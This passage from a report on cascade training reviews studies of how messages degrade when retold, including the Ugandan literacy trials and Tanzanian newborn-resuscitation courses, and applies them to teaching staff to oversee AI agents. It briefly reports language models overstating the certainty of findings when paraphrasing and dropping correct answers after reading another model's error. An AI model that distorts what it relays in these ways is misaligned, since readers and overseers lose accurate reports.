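Most of the lost details disappeared in the first 20 steps, and half of the hedges disappeared in the first step alone, so the findings are relevant to training cascades even though none has 100 tiers. Names of places and organisations lasted much longer. The anxious posts stayed anxious until Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to share the final version with a human reader. Only 27 percent then still read as anxious, and most of the rest had become hopeful. A trainer who asks a model to make a warning friendlier for staff could get a similar result without noticing. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

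A model told to share "the important parts" may take that as a reason to cut. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to a trainer's, such as paraphrasing a scientific finding or simplifying a sentence from a radiology report for a patient. Five models changed how certain a scientific finding sounded in 38 to 64 percent of their paraphrases. When they rewrote findings as newspaper copy, the figure reached 75 percent for one model. Most models raised the certainty about one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a report said that lung disease might explain what a scan showed, and the paraphrase said that it did.

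Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Larger models also made these errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the findings it rewrote as news. Extra instructions, including one to preserve certainty, cut the average share of findings changed in news rewriting from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining errors raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. These percentages are approximate because another model did the scoring and human judges agreed only loosely about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

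*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that a strong model passes facts along a chain almost without loss, but passes on planted errors just as faithfully. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models that had enough evidence to answer correctly still gave up as many as 32 percent of their correct answers after reading another model's mistake. Jagiello and Hills saw a similar effect when they handed out the original articles alongside a slanted message.

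An experiment in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) suggests that handouts will lose less if their writers consult the original material as well as the previous handout. Liu had AI agents play small games with hidden rules. In a chain of eight, each agent played once and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight turns, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory had after four. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. In the games with the largest loss, letting the writers also consult the full record of earlier games recovered 70 to 82 percent of it, with notes no longer than before. Telling the writers to record evidence or to revise the old note carefully made little difference.

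Liu's agents had to discover the rules, whereas a course manual already states them, so working from the original may help a trainer less. However, it takes almost no extra effort. A trainer who needs a one-page version should make it from the original manual rather than from a summary, and a translator should work from the original too. If an earlier summary may contain mistakes, it is safer to leave it out of the model's input.

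### Choosing channels that carry nuance

The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good, ran into this problem with its idea of "earning to give", the suggestion that some people should take a well-paid job so they can donate. The full argument depends partly on who would otherwise do the job and what else the person could do. Newspapers turned it into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

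In 2017, Kerry Vaughan proposed the "fidelity model of spreading ideas". According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, a channel is likely to have higher fidelity if it has room for more ideas, or more nuanced ones, and allows feedback. The Centre concluded that it should rely less on mass media and more on research articles and local, in-person conversations.

Critics of the fidelity model object that insisting on accuracy limits how many people an idea reaches. A newspaper reaches far more people than a philosophy paper, and a rough version is acceptable when a misunderstanding does little harm. Others accept the model but reject its advice to avoid social media. They argue that the ideas will circulate there anyway, and that if the originators stay away, people will hear only other people's rough versions.

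The first objection helps sort core content. Someone who remembers only that "AI makes mistakes" has a rough version of the line about fluent answers, which will serve them fairly well. But if they remember only "tell IT if the agent misbehaves", they have lost the instruction to stop it first, and the agent will keep running while they contact IT.

The model is a rule of thumb, not based on measurements, and the triclosan experiment counts against part of it. Participants in that experiment lost most of the content even though they talked face to face, had no time limit and could ask whatever they liked. A listener's questions help only if the speaker knows the answers, and from the second conversation on, no one taking part had read the articles. A trainer therefore needs to know more than the session covers or be able to reach someone who does.

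### From retelling to training

The people in these chains were new to the subject and had no slides, no practice and no test to pass. Nobody had told them which facts mattered, and many of the facts they dropped were trivial. Trainers have manuals and time to prepare, so a course will probably lose much less than the triclosan chain, where 27 of 30 pieces of information disappeared. The experiments are a better guide to how accounts change than to how much they lose. People tend to drop hedges and opposing views early, and what remains tends to suit the person telling it.

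Keeping a cascade short will not by itself preserve accuracy, because losses were often largest at the start of a chain. A good result in one branch is also weak evidence about the others, because accounts in separate chains diverged.

Retelling can exaggerate AI risk or play it down. The core message on catastrophe is that leading researchers disagree and nobody can reliably calculate the odds. A worried trainer might pass this on as "Some leading researchers think AI will cause a catastrophe", and the next might say that experts expect one. A sceptical trainer might say that nobody can show there is a danger, and the next might say that there isn't one. Each speaker could defend their small change, but one group of learners ends up afraid of a tool they could use safely, and the other stops checking what the tool does.

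None of the transmission chain experiments described here was about AI risk, but slant does affect how people see AI. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on AI health advice, people who read media text that stressed the risks saw more risk than people who read text that stressed the benefits. The slant of the text had a larger effect than whether the system was presented as a professional medical model or a general one.

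A designer can check for slant with the method from the triclosan study. Before the course, trainers mark on a line from 0 to 1 how dangerous they think AI is. An assessor then listens to a recording of each trainer's session and counts the alarming and reassuring statements. Suppose the original script has 12 alarming statements and 8 reassuring ones, so 60 percent are alarming. A session with 9 alarming statements and 1 reassuring one has moved to 90 percent, even if every statement in it is true. The assessor should compare each session with the script, not with an even split, because a sound lesson on what an agent can delete may reasonably contain more warnings than reassurances. If the worried trainers' sessions are above 60 percent and the sceptical trainers' are below it, the trainers' opinions are probably affecting what they teach.

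## How much learning is lost when training is cascaded

The people in the retelling experiments weren't teaching a course, so measuring what a real cascade loses takes a different kind of study. It needs three groups of similar schools: some where experts train the teachers directly, some where the training passes through an extra tier, and some with no programme. Few studies have all three. Kerwin and Thornton (2019), in *Making the Grade*, cite a review of education experiments in developing countries, which found that only 9 percent of the experiments had more than two groups. Their own trial, in Ugandan primary schools, comes closest to measuring the loss directly.

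### One reading programme, two ways of training teachers

The Northern Uganda Literacy Project teaches first-graders to read and write in Leblango, the language almost all of them speak at home. Ugandan teachers commonly point at a word on the board and have the class repeat it. The project trains them to teach phonics instead, so children learn to sound words out, and it gives them a script for every lesson. Mango Tree, the Ugandan company that developed the programme, tested and revised it for several years before the trial.

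Kerwin and Thornton sorted 38 schools into small groups of similar schools. Representatives of the schools drew tokens from an urn to decide which schools would get the full programme, a cheaper version or nothing new. In the full version, Mango Tree's staff trained the teachers. In the cheaper version, they trained government tutors, who trained the teachers.

| | Direct training | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
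| Who trained the teachers | Mango Tree staff | Government tutors |
| Course before each of three terms | 3–5 days, residential | 3–5 days, non-residential |
| Saturday workshops | 6 a year | 6 a year |
| Classroom visits per term | 5 | 2 |
| Slates for pupils, wall clocks | Yes | No |
| Cost per pupil per year | $19.88 | $7.14 |

In both versions, teachers learn a way of teaching, so they are the final learners, and their pupils' scores show how well the teachers used what they had learned. Examiners who did not know which group a school belonged to tested 1,481 children at both the start and the end of the 2013 school year.

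By the end of the year, pupils of directly trained teachers scored 0.64 SD higher in reading than pupils in schools without the programme. Pupils in the cascade schools scored only 0.13 SD higher. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three, so the cascade may have done nothing for reading. Raising a pupil's reading score by 0.2 SD also cost more through the cascade ($11.08) than through direct training ($6.23).

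### Easy skills and hard ones

The cascade did better on some skills than on others. The last column of this table shows the cascade's gain divided by the gain from direct training.

| Skill | Direct training (SD) | Cascade (SD) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the family name | 0.92 | 0.44 | 47% |
| Naming letters | 1.01 | 0.41 | 40% |
| Writing the given name | 1.31 | 0.45 | 34% |
| Reading a passage aloud | 0.48 | 0.07 | 15% |
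| Hearing the first sound of a word | 0.65 | 0.08 | 12% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Reading familiar words | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Sentence fluency in a short story | 0.38 | −0.33 | Below zero |

Many of these figures are imprecise because each group had only about 13 schools. The cascade's gains in name writing clearly meet the usual standards for ruling out chance, but its gain in letter names narrowly misses them, and neither figure for sentence fluency meets them.

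The most troubling results are in story writing. Examiners asked children to write about what they liked to do with their friends and marked the stories on seven qualities. Pupils in the cascade schools scored lower on all seven than pupils whose teachers had received nothing new. Two of the gaps, 0.31 SD for "voice" and 0.33 SD for presentation, are hard to attribute to chance even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

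Observers sat in on 440 lessons to find out why. Cascade teachers spent about as much time on reading and writing as directly trained teachers did, but used it differently. Pupils of directly trained teachers spent much more of their writing time composing their own text and less of it copying the teacher's. In the cascade classes, that shift was small and could be due to chance, and pupils spent more time tracing letters in the air.

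Kerwin and Thornton offer several explanations. Teachers may have moved their effort towards the skills the programme made easier to teach. The new method may have made their teaching worse at first, as new methods often do, and the cascade teachers may have had too little feedback to improve. The cascade teachers may also have needed the slates. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because each school received a whole package.

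### What else differed

The trial cannot show how much of the gap came from the extra tier, because the cascade teachers also had fewer visits and less equipment, and did not stay overnight at their courses. The published budget also includes $1.86 a pupil for parent meetings in the full version and nothing in the cheaper one.

The two groups of trainers also had different employers. Kerwin and Thornton cite a Kenyan study by Bold and colleagues in which an education programme raised test scores by 0.18 SD when a non-governmental organisation ran it and had no effect when the government ran it. Some of the Ugandan loss may therefore be due to the tutors' workload or how the government manages them, rather than anything they misunderstood.

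All these differences probably favoured direct training, so the overall reading gap of 0.51 SD is better treated as a rough upper limit on the learning lost by adding a tier than as an estimate of that loss.

On paper, a funder would have seen little difference between the two versions. They differed on three of 51 listed features of teacher training, the smallest difference between any two of the 26 programmes that researchers had coded with the list. A cascade with both the slates and clocks ($1.29 a pupil) and the extra visits ($1.69) might have done better. It would have cost about $10.12 a pupil, still roughly half the price of direct training, but the trial did not test it.

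IPA's *From Pilot to Scale* describes an ongoing study across 75 clinics that tests whether a health ministry's cascade is enough to reproduce a programme's effect or whether clinics need closer support.

### After three years

The cascade did considerably better in a larger trial. In 2014, the researchers expanded the experiment to 128 schools and followed a new group of first-graders. The programme trained second-grade teachers in 2015 and third-grade teachers in 2016 as the pupils moved up. *Teacher Effectiveness in Africa* (Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues, 2018) reports that after three years, direct training had raised reading scores by 1.35 SD and the cascade by 0.78 SD. A later analysis, *Reading for Life* (Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024), puts the gains at 1.23 and 0.71 SD. In both analyses, the cascade kept 58 percent of the gain from direct training, compared with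 20 percent after one year in the first trial.

The gap did not shrink between the first trial (0.51 SD) and the second (0.52 to 0.57 SD), although the scales are not strictly comparable. The cascade kept a larger share of the gain in the second trial because both groups gained much more.

That changes the cost comparison. If each year of the larger trial cost the same per pupil as 2013 did, each dollar improved reading by about 0.036 SD in the cascade and about 0.023 SD in direct training. A ministry with a fixed budget and many schools could reasonably choose the cascade on those numbers. The comparison is less useful if every learner has to reach a set standard, because it is based on average gains.

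Nobody knows why the cascade did better the second time. Practice may have helped, though tutors probably gained more of it than teachers, since the programme moved to a new grade each year while many tutors could repeat a course they had already taught. The missing slates may also have mattered less after first grade, because the full version supplied them only in that year. The larger trial also had less demanding entry rules, so its schools were different.

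The three-year results show the same difference between easy and hard skills. *Reading for Life* reports how many children could read aloud in Leblango at various speeds.

| Reading speed | No programme | Added by direct training | Added by cascade | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one word a minute | 59% | 38 points | 27 points | 71% |
| More than 20 words a minute | 9% | 27 points | 15 points | 56% |
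| More than 45 words a minute | 1% | 11 points | 6 points | 48% |

The last row is the standard children should reach by the end of third grade. The cascade kept a smaller share of the gain at higher standards, though it helped at every level. The three levels are points on one scale, so they are weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

Buhl-Wiggers and colleagues tested some of the children again about five years after the programme ended. Children from the directly trained schools were 0.71 SD ahead of the comparison group, and those from the cascade schools were 0.38 SD ahead. The gap between the directly trained and cascade schools was no longer statistically significant, but the follow-up tested 2,315 children instead of 6,114, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

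The average results of the larger trial also hide large differences between individual teachers. A pupil whose teacher was one standard deviation (SD) more effective scored 0.03 SD higher in schools without the programme and 0.20 SD higher in the directly trained schools. Buhl-Wiggers and colleagues conclude that the training helped the best teachers most. If trainers in a cascade respond similarly, some will gain very little from the experts' course, and everyone they teach will depend on them.

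### Cascades with little measured loss

A Portuguese programme called WhySchool had more encouraging results. It teaches school staff about mental health so that they can recognise pupils who need help and refer them. Mental health professionals gave 16 hours of training to school heads, coordinators and teachers with master's degrees, who then gave their colleagues 8 hours. *WhySchool project* (Moreira, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) followed 195 people in the first tier and 593 in the second, across 72 schools. Participants filled in questionnaires before the course and one to two weeks after it.

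The first tier gained more knowledge, but the second made moderate to large gains on all four measures: knowledge, stigma towards depression, openness to seeking help for themselves, and confidence in identifying and referring pupils. Openness improved significantly in the second tier but not in the first tier as a whole, partly because many first-tier members had started with high scores. Across all participants, knowledge rose by 1.12 SD and confidence by 0.87 SD.

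Although these Portuguese figures look better than Uganda's, the two cannot be compared directly because WhySchool had no control group. It compared people's scores with their own from a few weeks earlier, so the gains include whatever people would have picked up from answering the same 31 true-or-false questions twice. The Ugandan trial compared trained schools with untrained ones, and its results show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Writing scores in the cascade schools rose by 0.31 SD over the year, but scores in the schools without the programme rose by 0.47 SD.

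Comparing the two Portuguese tiers is also difficult. The first had twice the hours, better teachers and more senior participants, and any of these could explain its larger gain in knowledge. The teachers can also be compared with another 201 participants, mostly school psychologists, who received 8 hours directly from the specialists. The psychologists' group gained less confidence than the teachers, but it began with more knowledge, more confidence and far more previous training. It therefore had less room to improve, so its smaller gain is not evidence that colleagues teach as well as specialists.

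WhySchool still gives some reason for optimism. People who had learned the material from a colleague knew more of it a week or two later, and a severe loss between the tiers would probably have shown up. Moreira and colleagues credit the structured materials and specialists' continuing supervision of the first tier. The cascade also expanded slowly, with about three second-tier participants in the study for each person in the first tier. Questionnaires cannot show whether any participants handled a worried pupil differently.

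In *The Transfer of Content Knowledge in a Cascade Model of Professional Development* (2017), Turner, Brownhill and Wilson traced content knowledge from a programme's originators to local trainers and then to teachers. They used evidence from mentoring to judge what people knew by how they applied it in practice. They found that content knowledge generally reached the teachers, although some areas needed further training. Because mentors can correct the misunderstandings they notice, the study is better evidence for a cascade with mentoring than for one that ends with the workshop.

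Participants' opinions do not establish how much learning is lost. WhySchool teachers in both tiers were equally satisfied, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 6. In *In-Service Teachers' Perceptions of the Effectiveness of the Cascading Model* (Kihwele and Kihwele, 2025), the ten Tanzanian teachers interviewed said cascades were sporadic and poorly matched to their needs.

### Ordinary programmes are much shorter

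Programmes that researchers evaluate tend to be better than those most teachers attend. *Teacher Professional Development around the World* (Popova, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compared 139 large government-funded programmes in 14 countries, none of which had been rigorously evaluated, with 33 programmes whose effects on pupils' test scores had been measured.

Cascades were similarly common in the evaluated and government programmes, with between 50 and 60 percent of each using one. But the evaluated programmes were longer, lasting 60 hours on average compared with 13 for the government ones. About 64 percent of the evaluated programmes focused on subject content, compared with 27 percent of the government ones. The government programmes also gave teachers less opportunity to practise and less support back in their classrooms than the most effective evaluated programmes did.

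Even the cheaper version of the Ugandan programme included 15 to 21 days of courses and workshops a year, whereas 13 hours is about two days. The first trial also admitted only schools whose head teacher the local tutor considered engaged, and it asked for each school's two best teachers. The 58 percent of the gain that the cascade kept is therefore weak evidence of how much a two-day course would keep.

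Popova and colleagues also looked for features associated with better results among the 33 evaluated programmes. Pupils gained 0.10 SD more where teachers had practised giving lessons during the training. They gained 0.14 SD more where trainers made follow-up visits to review the material, but that difference could be due to chance. Programmes with these features probably differed in other ways too, and trials of coaching provide stronger evidence about visits. Still, when Popova and colleagues asked the people who ran 18 of the programmes what had made them work, five named follow-up visits, which tied for the most common answer. An organiser trying to save money may well cut the visits first, as Mango Tree did.

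### Slogans about AI and judgement about an agent

Simple items seem to survive a cascade better than complex ones. The Ugandan results show this after one year and, less sharply, after three. WhySchool is consistent with this, since a true-or-false test mostly measures whether people recognise facts. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from one programme and the skills differ in more than difficulty. For example, writing a sentence depended more than naming a letter did on equipment and feedback that the cascade schools lacked.

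In a course on AI, "An instruction to an agent is not a lock" is more like a letter name, because a learner can memorise it and repeat it correctly. Deciding whether to approve an agent's next action is more like writing a sentence, because each case is new. If the Ugandan pattern holds, a cascade could produce staff who know that AI makes mistakes but still approve the deletion of a shared folder. None of these studies looked at teaching about AI, so designers would have to test this prediction.

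The fall in story-writing scores suggests that a cascade could even leave people less able to supervise an agent than no training would. A trainer short of time may have learners recite the five steps of agent oversight and skip the exercise in which they refuse two of four proposed actions. Learners who can list the steps may then feel ready to supervise an agent and watch it less closely than before. A designer can check for this by comparing learners' results on the exercise with those of a few people who have not yet taken the course.

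The results for each core line also need to stay separate. In Uganda, on a test of letter names alone, the cascade would have seemed slightly better value than direct training, at 0.057 SD per dollar against 0.051. On the reading test, direct training was better value. A cascade might likewise teach the facts of an AI course cheaply but do poorly at teaching people when to refuse an action. The organiser could then leave the facts to the cascade and use the experts' limited time to run the exercises with final learners.

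## Where cascades break: trainers who never train, shortened sessions and forgetting

The Ugandan results come from a cascade in which the tutors did teach the teachers. Many cascades lose most of their reach before that point because people take the trainers' course and never run a session. Those who do run one may leave out the practice, and their learners may forget a skill before they need it.

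### How many trainers never train

Making Every Contact Count (MECC) is an English health programme that teaches staff to talk with the public about topics like smoking or diet during everyday encounters. Nichol, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Methods Evaluation of the “Train the Trainer” Model*, studied how the North East and North Cumbria spread it through trainers. Of the new trainers who completed a survey after their course, only 4.4 percent reported teaching the core MECC course.

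The Scottish suicide prevention course did better. Between 2008 and 2011, 97 people trained to teach it as part of Choose Life, a national initiative. Gask and colleagues found that 25 of them ran at least one session. Those 25 reached 1,155 people, about 46 each. If the other 72 had each reached as many, the total would have been nearly 4,500.

Rates in other programmes fall on either side of that 26 percent. Nichol and colleagues cite 20 percent for American training in public health emergencies. In the source of that figure, *Train-the-trainer as an educational model in public health preparedness* (2005), Orfaly, Frances and colleagues nevertheless judged the first year of the programme in Maine "successful and well received by participants". But of 140 mental health workers who trained to teach an American course on disasters in 2005 and 2006, 60 percent taught it within a year.

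The programmes counted in different ways, so these figures are not strictly comparable. The MECC figure depends on trainers reporting their sessions, and it probably misses trainers who worked the material into a staff induction or a team meeting. Still, none of these programmes got every trainer to train others, so planners have little reason to expect that theirs will.

### Why they don't start

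For *Exploring the ‘train the trainer’ model for delivering Making Every Contact Count*, Nichol, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) also interviewed 21 people about the MECC cascade, including 13 who had taken the trainers' course, and read survey comments from many more. They trace the problem to enrolment. Many people wanted to learn MECC for their own work and did not realise they had signed up to become trainers. The trainers' course was also easier to get into than the ordinary one. Managers encouraged staff to attend but often gave them no time to teach afterwards and nobody to teach. One of the Scottish trainers had a full diary and did not want the role: "I was sent because my manager knows I can deliver training."

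The course itself put others off. On one day, people who had never heard of MECC took the core course and began learning to teach it half an hour later. The slides contained public health statistics and theory that some trainers could not explain. One recalled, "I looked at the slides and went, I don't understand them", and avoided teaching that part. According to the survey, the trainers' course improved knowledge but not confidence or motivation. Confident and motivated people were more likely to intend to teach, but those who knew more were not.

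The longer trainers waited to run a first session, the more momentum they lost and the more they forgot, which must have made it harder to begin. One interviewee thought trainers should finish the course with a plan and with emails to their first learners already sent.

Employers could easily miss all this because they tended to count attendees. One trainer described the result as a list "in a folder with everyone's name on and nothing happens". Interviews in one region cannot show how much each obstacle mattered, but most of the obstacles existed before the trainers' course ended, so reminding trainers afterwards would often come too late.

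### What programmes tried

*MECC for Mental Health* (Araujo, King and colleagues, 2024) describes a related programme, run by the Royal Society for Public Health (RSPH), that tried several remedies at once. It recruited local trainers against a written list of competencies and offered £400 towards the cost of each trainer's time. Before teaching, each trainer had to go through a training plan with a more senior trainer. The programme also encouraged trainers to teach their first session in pairs, and 65 percent taught with a colleague.

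Only six of the 60 local trainers recruited dropped out, but the programme recorded just 362 final learners, fewer than seven for each remaining local trainer. Araujo and colleagues blame pressure on staff time for the slow uptake. Some trainers ran further sessions that they did not report. If all 54 remaining local trainers and nine lead trainers took the grants on offer (£1,000 for a lead trainer), these alone cost about £85 per recorded learner. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how many trainers would have taught without the help.

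In Scotland, trainers said that working in pairs and having a supervisor to phone gave them confidence, but a government target probably did more to fill the sessions. It required health boards to train half of their frontline staff in suicide prevention by 2010, which in effect made the training compulsory and let trainers hold it in working hours. As the target period ended, trainers began to worry that people would have to attend on their days off. Such a target raises attendance, but it also rewards counting the people trained, which hid the problem in MECC.

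Organisers can at least find out which trainers have stopped teaching by requiring a report after each course. According to RSPH's *Become a MECC trainer*, approved training providers must now submit an attendance report after each course so that learners can get their certificates. Learners who want a certificate have a reason to remind a trainer who forgets to report, and an organiser can phone trainers who have reported nothing.

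### Sessions that lose their practice

When a session does take place, the practice is the part most likely to be dropped. On the Scottish course, some participants objected to the filmed role-play. One trainer recalled participants saying that the filming infringed their human rights, and some hospital consultants refused to appear on video and stayed only half a day. Trainers also had to cope with staff shortages on the wards and poor rooms, including one that a trainer called "a cupboard in an office". A lecture is much easier to run under those conditions than a filmed role-play.

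Experienced trainers protected the exercise by telling people about the filming before the course, offering to talk through any worries, and refusing a certificate to anyone who skipped it. But Gask and colleagues found that some did not know how much flexibility the course allowed. Some MECC trainers shortened their course to make it easier to attend, while others left it alone for fear of spoiling it. A written core, like the one already described for AI risk, would have shown both groups what they had to keep and what they could change.

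Organisers rarely see a shortened session because they tend to check the top tier of trainers, where losses are less likely. In *Assessing fidelity of design and training of Making Every Contact Count*, Kemp, Aquino and colleagues (2024) compared recordings of two sessions at a mental health trust in northern England with the written materials. The trainers had used every technique the materials called for, but the trust's own specialists led both sessions. Nobody assessed the sessions run by the staff those specialists had trained, and Kemp and colleagues recommend doing that next.

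### Newborn resuscitation in Tanzania

Tanzania's health ministry noticed a similar failure in time to act. In 2013 it began a national programme based on Helping Babies Breathe. This course teaches birth attendants to dry and stimulate a newborn who is not breathing and, if that fails, to start ventilation with a bag and mask within the first minute. *Structured on-the-job training to improve retention of newborn resuscitation skills* (Drake, Bishanga and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened next.

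National trainers worked with district trainers to give a one-day course to staff from every hospital, health centre and dispensary that delivered babies in the regions covered. Each trainer had about six learners, and two or three learners shared a mannequin. At the end, the trainers tested every learner on a simulated birth. The learners took a mannequin, a guide and posters back to their workplace and promised to keep practising and to teach their colleagues.

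When trainers visited four to six weeks later and repeated the test, the average score had fallen from 80.5 to 70.7 percent. Most participants had done no more than tell their colleagues about the course, and in many places the mannequin was still in its packaging.

The programme team responded with a 13-page guide in Swahili. It covered four skills in two practice scenarios, one for a routine birth and one for a baby who needs ventilation. Each workplace also got a practice leader, usually the supervisor of the maternity ward, who had an extra day's training in how to teach. The leader looked through the birth register and watched colleagues to find a skill they were doing badly, then had them practise it for 10 to 15 minutes. A logbook on the ward recorded the sessions, and the visiting trainers inspected it.

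Eight new regions received this version from May 2014. The table compares scores on the day of the course with scores four to six weeks later.

| | First version, same day | First version, later | With guide and leader, same day | With guide and leader, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skills, all staff | 80.5% | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| Bag-and-mask ventilation | 85.4% | 79.2% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
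| Stimulating the baby | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| All skills, medical attendants only | 76.6% | 65.1% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The overall drop shrank from 9.8 points to 3.7, and skill at ventilation did not fall. Medical attendants, who have the least formal training, benefited most. Stimulation remained weak under both versions, so local practice did not fix every weakness.

The comparison covers 8,391 people, but the programme did not assign regions to the two versions at random. It ran the first version in eight regions and the second in eight others a year later, when the trainers also had more experience. Many people had no score from the follow-up visit, so the analysis includes only 53 percent of those the first version reached and 74 percent of those the second reached. The people left out may well have differed from those included. Even if the improvement was real, nobody can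 tell whether it came from the guide, the leader, or the knowledge that someone would inspect the logbook.

The scores are also limited as evidence about cascades, because they follow people who attended the central course and so measure forgetting more than loss between tiers. The visiting trainers also tested colleagues who had learned on the ward, but those colleagues had no earlier score and are not in the comparison. The unopened mannequins are better evidence about the next tier than any of the percentages.

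### Forgetting over months

A test after four to six weeks is also too early to show the full loss. Arlington, Kairuki and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of “Helping Babies Breathe”*, followed the same programme for longer and report that 87.1 percent of staff passed the test on the day of training, 79.4 percent after four to six weeks and 55.8 percent after four to six months. In focus groups described in *Provider experiences with the large-scale ‘Helping Babies Breathe’ training programme in Tanzania* (Isangula, Kassick and colleagues, 2018), staff said that one day of training was too short and that follow-up visits were critical for keeping their skills.

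In *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training*, Bang, Patel and colleagues (2016) followed 835 doctors, nurses and midwives in 71 hospitals and clinics in India and Kenya. They gave them a longer course, lasting three days, and later tested what a refresher could restore. Before the course, 74 percent passed a written test but fewer than 5 percent could ventilate a mannequin correctly. Afterwards, 99 percent passed both the written test and a full simulated resuscitation.

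An average of nearly seven months later, 99 percent still passed the written test, but only 81 percent passed the simulation. Multiple-choice questions alone would not have detected this decline. A half-day refresher, with video demonstrations and practice in pairs, brought the simulation pass rate back to 99 percent. The retest came straight after the refresher, so the recovery may also have faded.

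The skills declined even though the programme called for daily practice with the bag and mask and monthly visits from a trainer. Staff at the largest hospitals failed most often, at 28 percent, compared with 12 percent in the smallest clinics. Doctors reportedly practised less than nurses, saying they were too busy. People who attended more than 40 births a month did no better than those who attended a handful. Most babies breathe without help, so staff on a busy ward get much less experience of resuscitation than of births.

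Using an AI agent every day may be similar. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions gets almost no practice at stopping a harmful one, so experience with the tool is a poor reason to excuse anyone from a refresher.

Smaller programmes suggest that supervising real work can help. In Wilson, Ame and colleagues (2020), *Helping Babies Breathe (2nd edition) implementation on a shoestring budget in Zanzibar*, 59 midwives kept their gains for six months while supervisors observed deliveries, but the study had no comparison group. *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Helping Babies Breathe” Program in a Missionary Hospital* shows why such observation matters. Seven months after a one-day course at a rural hospital on the Tanzanian mainland, staff performed better on a mannequin than they had before the course. In real births, however, they ventilated and suctioned no more babies than before, and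 they stimulated fewer. The hospital later brought in six local trainers to run short, frequent practice on the ward.

### When trained people leave

A cascade can also lose skills when trained staff move or leave. Tanzanian hospitals moved trained staff to other departments, so a ward could be short of trained people soon after a successful course. Turnover was high in India and Kenya too, where 27 percent of the staff Bang and colleagues followed had arrived after the main courses and learned in catch-up sessions.

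Those sessions worked because the trainers were already on site. When trainers go home after one round, organisers have to arrange the teaching again. *Scaling up noncommunicable disease care in a resource-limited context* describes a project whose 30 master trainers had taught staff at their local health centres. In its second year, the project arranged "gap-filling" courses for people replacing trained staff who had left or changed jobs. If an organiser budgets for only one round, coverage will start to fall when the first trained person resigns.

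### The same breaks in an AI course

The table translates these failures into an office course on agent oversight. The signs are hypothetical, but the remedies come from the health programmes.

| Where it breaks | What the organiser sees | What programmes tried |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong people take the trainers' course | Participants ask how to use the agent themselves, and nobody can name the team they will teach | Recruiting against a list of competencies |
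| The first session keeps slipping | A month later the trainer has no date booked, and the agent's settings screen has changed | A required planning meeting before the first session |
| The trainer never trains | A colleague forwards the slides with "worth a look" | Teaching in pairs, paid time, attendance reports |
| The practice disappears | A two-hour session ends after 40 minutes, and nobody has stopped an agent | Warning people about the exercise beforehand, and no certificate without it |
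| Learners forget | Staff can recite "stop it first" but have to hunt for the stop control | A short practice guide, a local leader and refreshers |
| Trained people leave | Half of a team joined after the course | Catch-up sessions |

The evidence is strongest for the guide and the local leader, but even that evidence comes from comparing regions one after another. For most of the other remedies, the only evidence is reports from the people who used them.

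Practice is easier to check in AI training than in resuscitation training. In Tanzania, trainers had to visit each clinic to find out that a mannequin was still in its box. If learners practise with an AI agent in a test account, an organiser can check the account's log to see how many times someone stopped it. If 20 people attended and the log shows no stops, the organiser knows that the session was a talk without practice.

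The Tanzanian guide would also be easy to copy. The two scenarios in the new version could be the wrong-list and four-action exercises from the specimen core specification. A team leader could run either in ten minutes and choose between them using recent incident reports and approvals, much as the ward supervisors used the birth register. Unlike a bag and mask, the stop control may have moved since the last practice, so the leader should try the scenario alone first.

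## Selecting, coaching and certifying trainers

The English health trainers who avoided slides they did not understand had all finished the trainers' course. If they had been required to teach those slides to an assessor, the problem would have been found before they met any learners. A Norwegian programme for parents of children with behaviour problems has required something like this since its first therapists qualified in 2001. Of the cascades described here, it has the strongest evidence that later groups taught as well as the first.

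### Parent training in Norway

The programme, now called GenerationPMTO, comes from Oregon. Therapists teach parents to encourage good behaviour, set limits and solve problems with their children, and the parents use these skills at home. In cascade terms, the therapists are the trainers and the parents are the final learners. Two Norwegian ministries launched the programme across Norway in 1999. The American developers trained the first group of therapists, and ten of the most qualified then formed a national team that took over the training. In *Scaling up an Empirically Supported Intervention with Long-Term Outcomes*, Askeland, Forgatch and colleagues (2019) followed 521 people who started the training in seven successive groups, which they call generations.

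The 18-month course includes 21 days of workshops and a day of group coaching every two weeks. Trainees practise with families from their ordinary caseload, and at least five of those families must complete the programme. Trainees bring recordings of their sessions to coaching, so the coach can see how they teach instead of relying on their own account.

To qualify, a trainee submits four recorded sessions that show them introducing two core skills, encouragement and discipline, and helping parents who have had trouble using them. Assessors score each session from 1 to 9 in five categories: knowledge of the programme, structure, teaching, rapport with the parents, and how much the session helps the family progress. A score of 1 to 3 means "needs work", 4 to 6 is acceptable and 7 to 9 is good. The pass mark is an average of 6.0.

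The assessors are certified therapists with about 40 hours of training in scoring. They do not score trainees from their own region. Each year, the developers test whether the assessors score consistently.

| Generation | Year certified | Started | Certified | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001 | 40 | 34 | 6.94 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 2003 | 82 | 79 | 6.34 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2006 | 69 | 69 | 6.95 | 0.62 |
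| 4 | 2009 | 121 | 111 | 6.89 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2011 | 82 | 73 | 6.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2015 | 92 | 90 | 6.93 | 0.43 |
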